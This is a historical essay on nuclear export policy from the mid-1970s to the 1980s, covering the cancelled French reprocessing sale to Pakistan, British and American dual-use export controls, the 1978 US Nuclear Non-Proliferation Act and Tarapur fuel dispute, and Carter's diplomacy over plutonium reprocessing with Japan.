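Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after the country lost its 1971 war with India. He began negotiating for a French reprocessing plant in 1973, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). Pakistan's only power reactor, a small Canadian model near Karachi, ran on natural uranium and did not need plutonium. American officials thought the reprocessing plant would make no economic sense even if Pakistan built many more reactors.

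France and Pakistan signed the agreement on 17 March 1976. Five days later the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission announced plans for 24 nuclear power stations by the end of the 1990s. Craig (2014), in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, reports that the British embassy thought he was addressing foreign critics. British officials nevertheless spent months considering whether British companies could win some of the work. By October they had decided not to pursue it, partly because they suspected a weapons programme and partly because Pakistan was a poor credit risk and Britain had little to sell.

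France had strengthened the safeguards during the negotiations, and its officials cited this in July 1975 when they defended their export policy to the British. The resulting agreement, with its rule on copies, met the London Club's conditions. But British intelligence saw in March 1976 that Pakistan could learn reprocessing from the plant while obeying the rules, and that it could renounce the safeguards later.

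### Kissinger's offers and warnings

Kissinger did little about the sale in 1975. On 26 February 1976 he met Bhutto in New York and suggested that Pakistan could have more American weapons if it gave up the plant. Bhutto wanted the A-7, a long-range attack aircraft, and said that Pakistan would not need a nuclear option if its conventional defences were strong enough. But Congress was reluctant to arm a country that might be building a bomb, so Kissinger could not promise the aircraft while Bhutto kept the contract. Bhutto had little reason to give up a signed contract for weapons that Congress might block. The American ambassador in Islamabad, Henry Byroade, warned in April that a couple of squadrons of A-7s would not be enough to persuade Bhutto to give up the plant.

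Washington also asked the Shah of Iran to propose a shared regional plant. Kissinger privately called the idea a fraud, because Iran and Pakistan could divert the plutonium together. When the American ambassador raised the matter in May, the Shah agreed that Pakistan had no economic reason for its plant and said the French had told him so. If his account was accurate, French officials had doubts about the plant's purpose within two months of signing the contract.

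In August Kissinger went to Lahore, where he again offered Bhutto the A-7s and warned him that Jimmy Carter, if elected, might make an example of Pakistan. Bhutto refused. In France, the outgoing prime minister, Jacques Chirac, complained of American "hegemonic tendencies", and nearly all the newspapers condemned Kissinger. In July Kissinger had told his staff that the French would be furious if the United States sold Pakistan aircraft as a reward for cancelling a French order, and he had suggested that France sell Pakistan a reactor instead.

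In October, Kissinger told Pakistan's ambassador that Bhutto would not need reprocessing yet if he wanted it only for peaceful uses. The ambassador replied that this was correct. Craig treats the exchange as a tacit admission that Pakistan wanted a bomb, which is plausible, though the ambassador did not say so outright. Kissinger kept trying to arrange the aircraft deal until he left office, and by December he was willing to settle for postponing the plant.

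### What France decided, and when

Chirac resigned on 25 August 1976. A week later Giscard created and chaired a Council on External Nuclear Policy, made up of the ministers concerned, which gave him direct control over nuclear exports. In October the council declared that France would keep control of its own export policy but would not help nuclear weapons to spread. On 16 December it announced that France would authorise no more sales of reprocessing plants until further notice, though the halt did not apply to the contract with Pakistan.

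France then tried to persuade Pakistan to give up the plant voluntarily. In January 1977 British officials believed that the French had shown their willingness to cancel as clearly as they could, but that Bhutto would not concede before his election in March. Giscard privately called the sale a "bad mistake". He did not want to break the contract openly, because voters might think he had given in to Washington.

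The Pakistani army overthrew Bhutto in July 1977, and its leader, General Muhammad Zia ul-Haq, also insisted on the plant. France proposed redesigning it to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that could fuel a reactor but could not be used directly in a weapon. By mid-October Pakistan had rejected the change. France promised the Americans that it would deliver no more sensitive components and looked for a way out of the contract.

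According to the National Security Archive, France made the final decision to withdraw in early 1978, and Washington learned of it at the end of May. Giscard wrote to tell Zia that summer. Zia asked him to reconsider, in terms that a French official called "very tough, even insolent". Giscard replied that they might return to the question after the international fuel-cycle study that Carter had launched, but the Pakistanis understood that the sale was off. They announced the cancellation on 23 August.

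Stewart writes that France told Pakistan of its decision to withdraw in March 1977, which is probably a year too early. In October 1977 the American ambassador in Paris was still asking for adequate assurances that the contract would not go ahead. The French may well have hinted at cancellation in the spring of 1977, but they did not decide on it until 1978. Even in September 1978 they refused an American request for an explicit public statement, because they feared an attack from the Gaullists, according to the National Security Archive (2011).

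### Why Giscard changed course

Historians have to judge French motives mostly from what French officials told the Americans and the British, because a 2008 French law closes the country's own records on nuclear matters to research indefinitely.

American pressure forced the French government to keep defending the sale, and Carter made the sale a test of his relations with Paris. But Washington directed its threats mainly at Pakistan, whose aid it could cut off, and did in September 1977. With France it relied mostly on persuasion. Public pressure also made withdrawal harder, because Giscard had to avoid appearing to obey Washington. In August 1978, French officials learned that the American ambassador in Islamabad had told his Chinese colleague about the cancellation. They were annoyed, partly because the news might make France look as if it had given in.

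Giscard's own views explain more of the timing. He was already worried about proliferation by 1975, and the policy changed within months after he took charge of it through the new council. But his views do not explain why he let the sale go ahead in March 1976 or waited until 1978 to end it. He may have needed Chirac gone first, and he clearly hoped Pakistan would spare him the embarrassment of breaking a contract.

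Zia's refusal of the redesigned plant gave Giscard a reason to act. According to an account that the National Security Archive considers authoritative, the refusal convinced the French that Pakistan wanted the bomb. Any Pakistani leader would have found it hard to accept new conditions on a signed contract that had become a matter of national honour, so the refusal did not prove this. But Pakistan had no reactor that needed pure plutonium, and the French had long known that the plant made little economic sense, so the refusal probably confirmed a suspicion they already held.

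France also had less to lose commercially than the plant's price suggests. It was planning to expand its own reprocessing works and treat other countries' spent fuel there. British officials, who had similar plans, concluded that this service was more profitable than selling the technology. France still wanted to sell Pakistan other things. It was helping to pay for a truck factory there, and a French adviser hoped that sales of Mirage fighters would satisfy the Gaullists who complained about lost business. Zia's government may have hoped to use the truck contract to revive the nuclear one, but French diplomats ruled that out.

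The cancellation left Pakistan with a partly built plant at Chashma, on the Indus, and an uncertain amount of French technical information. Pakistan asked suppliers in Italy, Japan and Spain to help finish it. It also refused to promise Washington that it would not build a reprocessing plant itself, and Agha Shahi, who ran Zia's foreign policy, insisted on Pakistan's "unfettered right to do what it wishes". Even so, the building remained little more than a shell for decades. France's withdrawal therefore slowed Pakistan's progress towards plutonium, but by 1978 Pakistan was relying mainly on uranium.

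### A query from Swindon

In December 1976, the month in which France stopped new reprocessing sales, the head of a small electrical company in Swindon became suspicious when a West German consultancy ordered electrical inverters for a government ordnance factory in Pakistan. He thought they were meant for centrifuges. He told British Nuclear Fuels, the state-owned fuel company that had bought similar equipment from him, and it agreed. His company needed the £400,000 order to avoid laying off workers.

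Pakistan had Urenco's centrifuge designs through A. Q. Khan and was now buying parts in Europe for a centrifuge plant. Because complete centrifuges were on the suppliers' lists, it bought industrial goods that were not. Michael James, the Department of Energy official who handled the Swindon case, was amazed that nobody in government had heard of such a plant and asked whether the intelligence services were "all writing spy novels".

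Britain had no clear legal power to stop the sale, so it asked West Germany to look into the consultancy. British government lawyers argued that the consultancy was the real supplier to Pakistan, which would make the sale a German responsibility. Craig recounts that West Germany took nine months to answer. In September 1977 its export office agreed that the inverters were for an enrichment plant, but said that German law did not apply because a British company was making and exporting them. Officials in London feared that the company could claim compensation if they blocked the order without good legal grounds. When they decided to let the order proceed and tighten the rules later, the first batch had already been shipped.

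The London Club was still meeting in the month of the first shipment, but although its members had talked about "grey area" goods since 1975, they had not seriously discussed how to control them. Britain had no agreed rule to cite, either to stop its own exporter or to persuade the Germans.

American officials were slow to see the danger because their intelligence agencies expected Pakistan to use plutonium. A British official told an American counterpart about the inverters over dinner in Vienna that autumn. Craig found no sign of an American reaction before the late summer of 1978, although Stewart cites a March memorandum to Joseph Nye, Carter's non-proliferation official, about a British inquiry. A CIA study in April 1978 concluded that even a crude Pakistani device was probably many years away, but it did not consider enrichment. British analysts had argued a year earlier that centrifuges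 were a greater danger than reprocessing, because a centrifuge plant was smaller, cheaper and easier to build. They were right about Pakistan, though Britain also had a commercial interest in the argument because it wanted to reprocess foreign fuel.

### Controls by telegram

When Britain put inverters under export control in the autumn of 1978, it told other suppliers that it had found a "potentially serious loophole" and asked them to take similar steps. On 4 November the United States followed with a message to twelve governments, which was mainly about Pakistan's attempts to finish the French plant but also mentioned the inverters. André Jacomet, a French adviser on non-proliferation who saw a draft, predicted the most trouble from Italy and West Germany.

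A Spanish official promised Britain that his government would help close every loophole. In reply to the American messages, the Dutch were fully cooperative, while Sweden worried about how to control goods not on the trigger list. A West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan had such plans and was confident that his country's controls were more than adequate, though Pakistan had already made significant purchases there. The United States sent about 300 such messages over the next three years, according to the National Security Archive.

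Stewart argues that the London Club would probably have become the main forum for these controls if it had kept meeting. But he also reports that Britain made its approaches privately because its officials were wary of giving the Soviet Union, a club member, an opportunity to exploit the affair in Pakistan, and because France preferred informal contacts. Further meetings would not have removed either reason.

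The controls came too late to stop Pakistan. By Stewart's account, the country had working centrifuges in 1978, and it soon learned to make its own inverters. In January 1979 American intelligence estimated that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology for an enrichment plant, and that suppliers' export controls could only "marginally complicate" the programme. American officials still thought it worthwhile to delay the programme and raise Pakistan's costs.

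During the 1980s some governments controlled particular dual-use goods and others did not. When Britain raised the control of centrifuge components with the Zangger Committee in 1981, it hoped that the committee's wider membership and basis in the NPT would protect it from accusations of discriminating against developing countries. But the committee could list only specifically nuclear equipment, which excluded most of what Pakistan was buying. Iraq bought dual-use goods for its secret nuclear programme in much the same way, and the suppliers adopted a common dual-use list only after inspectors uncovered that programme.

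## What happened when the United States made full-scope safeguards a condition by law?

French opposition had kept full-scope safeguards out of the London Guidelines. In March 1978, two months after the fifteen suppliers wrote to the IAEA, the United States made them a legal condition of its exports. India became the test case because in 1963 the United States had promised it fuel for two power reactors.

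### What the law required

President Carter signed the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* on 10 March 1978. Like the London Guidelines, it required IAEA safeguards on exported goods, physical protection, and a promise not to make nuclear explosives, but it was stricter in other respects.

| | London Guidelines | American law of 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on all the buyer's nuclear activities | Not required | Required after a grace period |
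| Seller's consent to reprocessing of supplied fuel | Seller should try to obtain it | Required |
| Seller's consent to resale | Only for sensitive plants and technology, heavy water and weapons-usable material | Required for all nuclear material and reactors too |
| Buyer explodes a device or breaks its safeguards agreement | Suppliers consult | American exports stop, unless the President waives the ban |

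The full-scope rule applied to every export licence application filed after 10 September 1979. It also applied to earlier applications whose first shipment would occur on or after 10 March 1980.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, had to find that an export met the legal criteria before it could issue a licence. If it could not make that finding, the application went to the President, who could authorise the export by executive order if he judged that refusal would seriously harm non-proliferation or endanger national security. Congress could then block the order within 60 days in session, but only if both Houses voted against it.

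This procedure was a compromise. According to a State Department legal memorandum, printed in U.S. Senate hearings (1980), the first bills would have applied the full-scope rule to all exports after 18 months and let either House overturn a waiver. Carter's officials objected that a unilateral rule would push buyers to use other suppliers or build their own plants. Congress kept the rule but made waivers easier to grant and harder to overturn.

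Under another provision, the United States would stop nuclear exports to any country that agreed, after the law took effect, to sell a non-nuclear-weapon state a reprocessing plant under that state's national control. The provision did not cover West Germany's contract with Brazil or France's with Pakistan, which predated the law. It made new sales of this kind less profitable for suppliers that still needed American uranium or enrichment.

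The President also had to start renegotiating all existing nuclear cooperation agreements. New agreements would give the United States a say over the reprocessing of any fuel used in an American-supplied reactor, even if the fuel came from another country. In return, the law promised reliable fuel supplies to countries with good non-proliferation policies. It proposed an international fuel authority and a temporary stockpile of low-enriched uranium for use until the authority existed. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that these assurances were either a weak incentive or had not materialised.

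### Canada's earlier embargo

Canada had already gone further on its own. It suspended nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test and, according to the GAO, began in 1977 to withhold uranium from countries that were outside the NPT or lacked full-scope safeguards.

In January 1977 Canada also stopped uranium shipments to the European Community and Japan. The main obstacle was Canada's other new terms, including a say over reprocessing, rather than full-scope safeguards, since Japan and most Community members had joined the NPT. Both buyers needed the uranium, and about a year later they agreed to new terms and shipments resumed. India, by contrast, never accepted the Canadian conditions and finished a Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan without Canada's help. The embargo worked on customers that wanted to keep buying and already accepted most of Canada's terms.

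### The promise of fuel for Tarapur

American companies had built two power reactors at Tarapur, on the coast north of Bombay. Under the 1963 agreement, the United States would supply all the reactors' enriched uranium for their expected life of thirty years. India would use only American fuel, keep it under safeguards, and not reprocess it without American consent. After the 1974 test, India also promised in writing to use the fuel only at Tarapur. By 1980 it had received more than 200 tons. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told the U.S. Senate that India had so far met its obligations under the agreement.

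India argued that a later American law could not add a condition to this contract. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the upper house of parliament that the United States had not formally broken the agreement. *Breach of an agreement*, an Indian newspaper editorial reproduced in the Girilal Jain Archive, argued that in essence it had, because supply would now depend on safeguards that the original deal had never mentioned. India had a good legal case, since a government cannot normally use its own laws to excuse breaking an international agreement.

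American critics answered that India had broken faith first, by using American heavy water to make the plutonium for its 1974 explosion. But India had bought the heavy water under a different contract, and the United States kept shipping fuel to Tarapur after learning how India had used the heavy water.

India also rejected full-scope safeguards in principle for as long as the nuclear-weapon states did not accept them. *U.S.-India safeguards dispute* lists two further Indian conditions, a comprehensive test ban and significant moves towards nuclear disarmament. It also shows that the United States had little to bargain with. Of India's fifteen major nuclear facilities running or under construction, the United States had supplied only Tarapur, and twelve of the others had no IAEA safeguards. The United States was in effect asking India to accept safeguards on those twelve in exchange for fuel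 for Tarapur.

The American ambassador in New Delhi had asked India to consider full-scope safeguards and to give up peaceful explosions, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Desai was more willing than his predecessor, Indira Gandhi, to give up explosions, but no more willing to accept inspections. When he visited Washington in June 1978, Carter promised every effort "consistent with American law" to keep Tarapur supplied, as ThePrint recounts. This promise did not resolve the dispute over safeguards. The historian Jayita Sarkar (2019) concludes in *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* that Carter's diplomacy with India that year achieved little of substance.

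Fuel shipments continued during the grace period. Carter overruled the NRC to allow one in April 1978, and the NRC itself approved another in March 1979. Commissioner John Ahearne voted for the second shipment partly because he thought Desai's government had turned away from nuclear weapons. In January 1980 Gandhi returned to power and declined to rule out further "peaceful" nuclear experiments.

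### The Commission's refusal

Two more fuel applications were then pending, each for nearly 20 tons. The applicant had filed the first in September 1978 and the second on 17 August 1979, about three weeks before the deadline. But neither shipment had left by 10 March 1980, so the case depended on what Congress had meant by "would occur".

The State Department thought the phrase referred to the date the applicant had expected when it applied. The second application had asked for shipment in February 1980. A Senate committee report gave this reading some support, because it explained the 1980 date as a way to prevent a rush of early applications for fuel that nobody yet needed. Lawyers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the State Department's position "not defensible". They thought Congress had set a fixed deadline, and that the department's reading would let an application stay exempt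 for years while officials delayed.

The wording was ambiguous enough to support either side, but the State Department was relying on a delay it had largely caused. The NRC had asked in August 1979 how changes in India's government affected the case. The State Department (1980) replied on 7 May 1980, two months after the deadline.

On 16 May the NRC found that it could not license the fuel. India did not have full-scope safeguards, and the commissioners also doubted that its assurances met the law's other criteria, since India considered itself bound only while American supplies continued. They added that they were not recommending for or against the export. Commissioner Richard Kennedy supported a presidential order to allow it. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky complained that the State Department had announced beforehand that Carter would overrule a refusal.

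### Carter's order and the votes in Congress

On 19 June 1980, President Carter sent Congress an order authorising the export to India of 39,718 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, along with spare parts (Carter, 1980, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*). The administration insisted that both shipments fell within the grace period. If they did, it could tell other countries that it had not waived the full-scope rule for India.

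Christopher defended the order before two Senate committees. He argued that if the United States refused to supply the fuel, India would probably regard the 1963 agreement as over and might then reprocess the spent fuel, withdraw it from safeguards, or send it to another country without American consent. He also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet Union had just offered India $1.6 billion in arms on generous terms, and he thought it might well supply the fuel too.

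Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford, told the committees that India was holding the spent fuel "hostage". The fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 125 bombs at 8 kilograms each. More American fuel would add to this stock. The agreement would expire in 1993, and Rowen thought India would then be free to use the plutonium as it liked. Senator John Glenn, who had helped write the law, said it would be extremely difficult to refuse any other country after this shipment.

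Christopher was more convincing about the immediate danger, because a refusal would have given India a reason to end restrictions it was still observing. But the same argument would apply to every later shipment, and his only plan for ending the dependence was to hold more talks over the next year or two.

On 18 September the House of Representatives rejected the order by 298 votes to 98. Six days later the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let it stand. Both Houses had to object to block the export, so it could proceed. The first bills would have let either House block a waiver of the full-scope rule. Under a similar procedure, the House vote alone would have stopped the fuel.

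The Indian government welcomed the Senate's decision, according to the State Department, but soon asked about the second load. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie (1980) reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* that he had asked his staff when India would really need it.

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress could not overturn executive decisions by resolutions that the President had no chance to veto. Since then, Congress has had to pass a joint resolution to block an export of this kind. If the President vetoes the resolution, Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each House to override the veto.

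### French fuel under the American agreement

Any new application for Tarapur would clearly fall under the full-scope rule. President Ronald Reagan could have waived the rule, but he would have had to do so repeatedly and face Congress each time. In July 1982, when Gandhi visited Washington, the United States and India announced that France would supply the fuel instead. The rest of the 1963 agreement, including its safeguards, stayed in force. The two governments still disagreed about whether India could reprocess the spent fuel.

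France had no full-scope rule, and the London Guidelines allowed it to make the sale. A rival supplier that sells what another refuses usually weakens restraint, but Washington wanted France to step in. The arrangement left the American law formally intact and kept inspections going at Tarapur. It also removed whatever pressure the law had put on India, which now had its fuel and still kept its other plants closed to inspectors.

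The critics were therefore only partly right that the law cost Washington its influence over the spent fuel. A complete refusal in 1980 might have done so, but the French settlement avoided that. When the agreement expired in 1993, India signed a new agreement with the IAEA that kept the material under safeguards, so Rowen's fear did not come true either. By then France had adopted full-scope safeguards and stopped supplying Tarapur. Russia later provided fuel for the plant.

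### Renegotiation with Europe and Japan

The American agreements with Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation, dated from 1958 to 1960 and gave the United States no general right to approve reprocessing. Under the new law, the lack of this right was enough by itself to stop exports. Euratom could get a two-year exemption if it agreed within 30 days to renegotiate.

Euratom refused to negotiate, and American exports to it stopped in April 1978. In July it agreed to "discuss" the agreements, provided that reprocessing was left out until Carter's international fuel-cycle study ended. Washington accepted this as sufficient and resumed exports. When the study ended in February 1980, Euratom still would not negotiate, so the President extended the exemption for a year, then for another. The GAO auditors thought these annual extensions irritated European governments and might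 serve no useful purpose. Some officials told them that the export ban had not helped persuade Euratom to negotiate.

The exemptions continued until a new agreement took effect in 1996. Canada had obtained interim terms from the same governments in about a year, but it was selling uranium in a tight market, whereas European buyers of American enrichment could increasingly turn to Urenco, Eurodif or the Soviet Union.

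Japan was more willing to negotiate, though its new agreement did not take effect until 1988. Washington obtained the consent rights that the law required but agreed in advance to let Japan reprocess for up to thirty years, which left few occasions to refuse. In a legal opinion, GAO objected that Congress had not intended a blanket approval to replace later decisions, and that such an approval deprived Congress of oversight.

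Other renegotiations went slowly. The officials had chosen to start with the countries most likely to agree. By early 1981 the United States had revised its agreements with Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA, but not those with Euratom and seventeen countries. None of the four partners with revised agreements caused serious concern about proliferation. The President had also concluded new agreements with Peru and Morocco.

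Officials pointed out that twelve countries with unrevised agreements already had safeguards on all their nuclear activities, so counting the old agreements overstates the problem. The main difficulties were with holdouts such as Israel, which had initialled a draft agreement in 1976. When Washington presented a stricter version in 1979, Israel replied that it did not want an agreement "at this time".

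### What American exporters lost

American companies supplied 86 per cent of the reactor capacity exported to non-communist countries from 1970 to 1973. Their share fell to 45 per cent from 1974 to 1977, and to 39 per cent in the first three years of the new law. Most of the decline happened before the law existed, as French and German manufacturers caught up. The 39 per cent figure covers only twelve reactors, four of them American, so one or two orders could have changed it considerably.

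GAO concluded that nobody could isolate the law's effect on sales. Spain, for example, bought from West Germany because the financing was better. South Korea bought two French reactors in 1980 mainly to honour earlier commitments, although American officials thought US non-proliferation policy had contributed.

The clearest lost sale was in Argentina. The American firm Combustion Engineering was a leading contender for a contract worth about $60 million to make a reactor vessel and other parts. Argentina would not accept full-scope safeguards, and the order went to a German firm while the American and Argentine governments were still looking for a way around the problem. Argentina also chose a West German heavy-water reactor and a Swiss heavy-water plant. Because West Germany and Switzerland did not have the same rule, the American law did not stop Argentina from getting any of this equipment.

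Foreign customers complained more generally that the United States was an unreliable supplier. The government approved most minor exports on time but was late with the great majority of major ones, such as reactors and highly enriched uranium. Some utilities that cancelled American enrichment contracts mentioned the risk of delayed licences. Their distrust had begun in 1974, when Washington stopped taking new orders for enrichment, and the suspension of exports to Euratom gave them another reason for it. The trade survived, however, and according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Japan bought about $4 billion of American nuclear material between 1989 and August 1994, and Euratom countries about $1.1 billion.

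### Did the law set a standard for others?

When Carter signed the law, he predicted that other countries would "ultimately join us" (Carter, 1978, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*). Supporters of the law can point out that they did in 1992, when the suppliers made full-scope safeguards a common condition.

For several years, however, hardly any supplier followed. Canada and Australia had strict policies of their own and did not need persuading. At the 1980 NPT review conference, the United States failed to win support for making full-scope safeguards a condition of new supply. American officials did not ask the London Club to reconvene, because they thought other suppliers would first have to accept their general approach. By 1981, other countries had not fully accepted any of the common export policies proposed in the law.

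It is hard to credit the law with the 1992 agreement, which came fourteen years later, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme had changed many governments' minds. But the law made it harder for Washington to abandon full-scope safeguards. In 1975 Kissinger had dropped the demand for them to keep France in the London talks. After 1978, a President who wanted to sell to a country without them had to justify each exception to Congress, as Carter did over Tarapur. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that American law still sets requirements for nuclear cooperation agreements and lets the President exempt an agreement from them.

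## Did Carter's campaign against plutonium persuade other countries?

The 1978 law governed what the United States sold. President Carter also wanted other governments to stop separating plutonium for fuel, whoever had built their plants. He relied mostly on argument and example to persuade them. His officials did not believe that inspections could make a store of plutonium safe, because a government could renounce its safeguards and terrorists could steal the material.

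### From Ford's doubts to Carter's decision

Until 1976 American planners assumed that utilities would reprocess their spent fuel and recycle the plutonium, at first in ordinary reactors and later in breeders, which make more plutonium than they consume. President Ford dropped this assumption on 28 October 1976, five days before the election. His *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976) said that reprocessing was no longer "necessary and inevitable" and should wait until the world could control its risks. He asked all countries to avoid exporting reprocessing and enrichment plants for at least three years and to sell fuel services instead. He also offered to place surplus American civil plutonium in an international store under the IAEA, once one existed.

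According to Stewart, British officials believed they had persuaded Washington to ask for restraint instead of a moratorium. The difference was slight, because a supplier that followed Ford's advice would still have signed no such contract before late 1979.

Carter had already opposed reprocessing in his campaign. *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002) points out that this position appealed to environmentalists while letting him reassure the nuclear industry that he accepted nuclear power. He found expert support in *Nuclear Power Issues and Choices*, a study published in March 1977, funded by the Ford Foundation and administered by the Mitre Corporation. The study group's 21 members concluded that recycling plutonium would save little or no money, that uranium was more plentiful than the industry supposed, and that breeder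 reactors could be delayed. One member, Harold Brown, had become Carter's defence secretary, and another, Joseph Nye, was running his non-proliferation policy.

On 7 April Carter's *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977) indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and postponed commercial breeder reactors. He promised to produce more enriched uranium for foreign customers, proposed an international study of fuel cycles, and kept the embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

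One of the two big projects affected by the decision was a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, which a private company had nearly finished. Carter refused the plant federal encouragement and money, and this stopped it because the owners needed government help with the parts they had not yet built. He did not ban the extraction of plutonium, although *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*, a newspaper report of 9 April 1977, said that he had "outlawed" it. Later that year the Department of Energy announced that it would take over the spent fuel that utilities had meant to reprocess, according to *An Evaluation of Federal Support of the Barnwell Reprocessing Plant* (1978). Nearly all of that fuel is still at the power stations.

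The other project was a demonstration breeder at Clinch River, Tennessee. Its expected cost had grown from $699 million in 1971 to $2.2 billion in 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics*, and construction had not begun. Carter wanted to confine breeders to research, but Congress kept funding Clinch River until 1983. The administration hoped to lead by example, according to an account published by PBS, but foreign governments could see that the example was incomplete.

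Carter told reporters that he was not trying to impose his will on Japan, France, Britain and West Germany, which he said already had reprocessing plants in operation. But he hoped they would join him, according to the transcript in *Nuclear Power Policy* (1977). Japan's plant had not in fact started up, and could not without American consent.

### When does plutonium pay?

Carter's economic case depended on the price of uranium, the cost of reprocessing, and how fast the world would build reactors. Take recycling in ordinary reactors first. The plutonium and leftover uranium from a kilogram of spent fuel can replace roughly 2 kilograms of newly mined uranium. Let p be the price of a kilogram of uranium and R the cost of reprocessing a kilogram of spent fuel. Let A be what the owner saves on enrichment and waste disposal, less the extra cost of making fuel with plutonium in it. Recycling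 pays if

2p + A > R.

Suppose that R is $500 and A is $100. The owner then profits only if uranium costs more than $200 a kilogram. In 1978, near the top of the market, it cost about $110, so the owner would lose $180 on every kilogram of spent fuel. A large reactor discharges about 30 tonnes a year, so the annual loss would be $5.4 million, or perhaps 3 per cent of the value of its electricity. A government with other reasons for wanting plutonium could easily accept that loss.

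Breeders involve larger sums. An ordinary large reactor uses about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, and a breeder needs almost none, but it costs more to build. If the extra construction cost is K and the yearly charge for capital is r, the breeder is cheaper when

200,000 × p > r × K.

This leaves out the cost of reprocessing the breeder's fuel, which makes the breeder look cheaper than it would be. With an extra cost of $500 million and a capital charge of 10 per cent, uranium would have to reach $250 a kilogram, more than twice its 1978 price, for the breeder to compete.

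The price of uranium would depend on how many reactors were built. Governments gave the international fuel-cycle study forecasts of 850 to 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity outside the communist countries by 2000. At 200 tonnes per gigawatt, those reactors would need 170,000 to 240,000 tonnes of uranium a year, while mines outside the communist countries were producing about 44,000. Anyone who believed the forecasts had good reason to expect uranium to become much more expensive, and to start developing breeder reactors early because they would take decades to perfect.

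Countries with little uranium also valued plutonium as insurance against supply cutoffs. The United States had coal, uranium mines and its own enrichment plants, while Japan got about three-quarters of its energy from Middle Eastern oil producers. Washington had also just stopped taking new enrichment orders, and Canada had just stopped uranium shipments to Japan. Plutonium from fuel Japan had already bought would be in Japan, where no exporter could withhold it.

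A stock of uranium would have been cheaper insurance than a breeder reactor. Ten years' supply for one reactor cost about $220 million at 1978 prices, or $22 million a year in capital charges, against $50 million for the breeder in the example. But Japan would have had to buy the uranium from exporters it distrusted and then have most of it enriched in the United States. The American argument was right about costs, but the United States was the supplier whose conduct had made other countries want independence.

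### The bargain over Tokai-mura

Japan had built a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura, north-east of Tokyo, for about $200 million. A French contractor had supplied the design, and earlier American governments had encouraged the project. Most of the fuel came from the United States. Under the two countries' agreement, the United States had to agree with Japan that safeguards at the plant would be effective, so it could delay the start. It had no comparable right over reprocessing in the European Community.

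Vice President Walter Mondale raised the subject in Tokyo soon after the inauguration and called reprocessing plants "simply bomb factories", according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Costello, 2003), a history of the dispute based on declassified American papers. In March Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda sent Ryukichi Imai, a nuclear industry adviser, to Washington. Imai argued that Japan had planned its programme with American guidance and had joined the NPT for the benefits of Article IV, which the United States now seemed about to deny. He proposed limiting reprocessing to the few advanced countries that could justify it.

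*Non-Proliferation and Reprocessing in Japan* (1977) records a meeting on 14 April at which Imai conceded to Nye and a colleague that plutonium was not yet an economic fuel. He still wanted Japan to be able to extract, handle and burn it for research. American officials found his proposed limit on other countries "frankly discriminatory". That description also fit what Carter had told reporters a week earlier, when he accepted existing plants but opposed new ones.

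Fukuda had liked Carter's remarks about Japan and was disturbed when lower-ranking officials seemed to contradict them. He publicly called the plant a matter of life and death. In June the Americans asked whether the plant could run without ever producing pure plutonium, and a joint team spent two weeks in Japan examining fourteen technical alternatives. The main one was coprocessing, which leaves the plutonium mixed with uranium, much as France would soon propose to Pakistan. The team estimated that changes could cost between $240 million and $2.2 billion, including interest on idle plants. None of the alternatives was foolproof, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that a country with a suitable facility might separate the mixed plutonium within days.

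Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador, cabled on 12 July that further delay would do lasting and widespread damage. Carter wrote on the message that he would personally speed up a compromise. The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003) credits Mansfield with changing the president's mind, and the timing supports this.

Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) set out three courses for Japan's plant in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*. Japan could run the plant as designed while the IAEA tested better safeguards there, run it as designed until it had processed about 70 tons of fuel and then experiment with coprocessing, or wait until engineers had modified it. They recommended the second. They also looked for ways to explain why Japan's plant could operate while the American one at Barnwell could not, and noted that Barnwell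 was more than six times as large, that the United States already had experience of reprocessing, and that the American breeder programme did not need Barnwell's plutonium.

The agreement that September gave Japan rather more than they had recommended. *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan* reports that the plant was allowed to process up to 99 tons of spent fuel over two years without modification. That amount contains over 600 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 80 bombs. In return, Japan put off building a plant to convert the plutonium into a form usable in reactor fuel, and postponed a decision on coprocessing. It also agreed to say that plutonium posed a serious proliferation danger and that its commercial use would be premature.

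Carter thus won a public endorsement of his argument from a country that was about to start separating plutonium. The governments extended the arrangement beyond its two-year limit. A State Department telegram (1981) shows that in January 1981 Washington approved another 50 tons in exchange for a Japanese promise to take no step towards a second plant before June. Japanese utilities also needed American permission for each shipment of spent fuel to Britain or France. This requirement could irritate Japan, but Washington was rarely prepared to refuse. The appendixes to the House Committee on International Relations' *Nuclear Fuel Transfer for Reprocessing* (1978) contain official analyses of such requests from Tokyo Electric and Kansai Electric.

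### A study open to buyers

Carter's plan for an international evaluation was better received at first. The leaders of the main Western economies accepted it in principle at their London summit in May 1977. Carter thought it very significant that they would publicly support a study of such a divisive subject. In his internal directive on non-proliferation, he also sought a worldwide pause in sensitive nuclear work while experts looked for fuel cycles that did not give access to weapons material.

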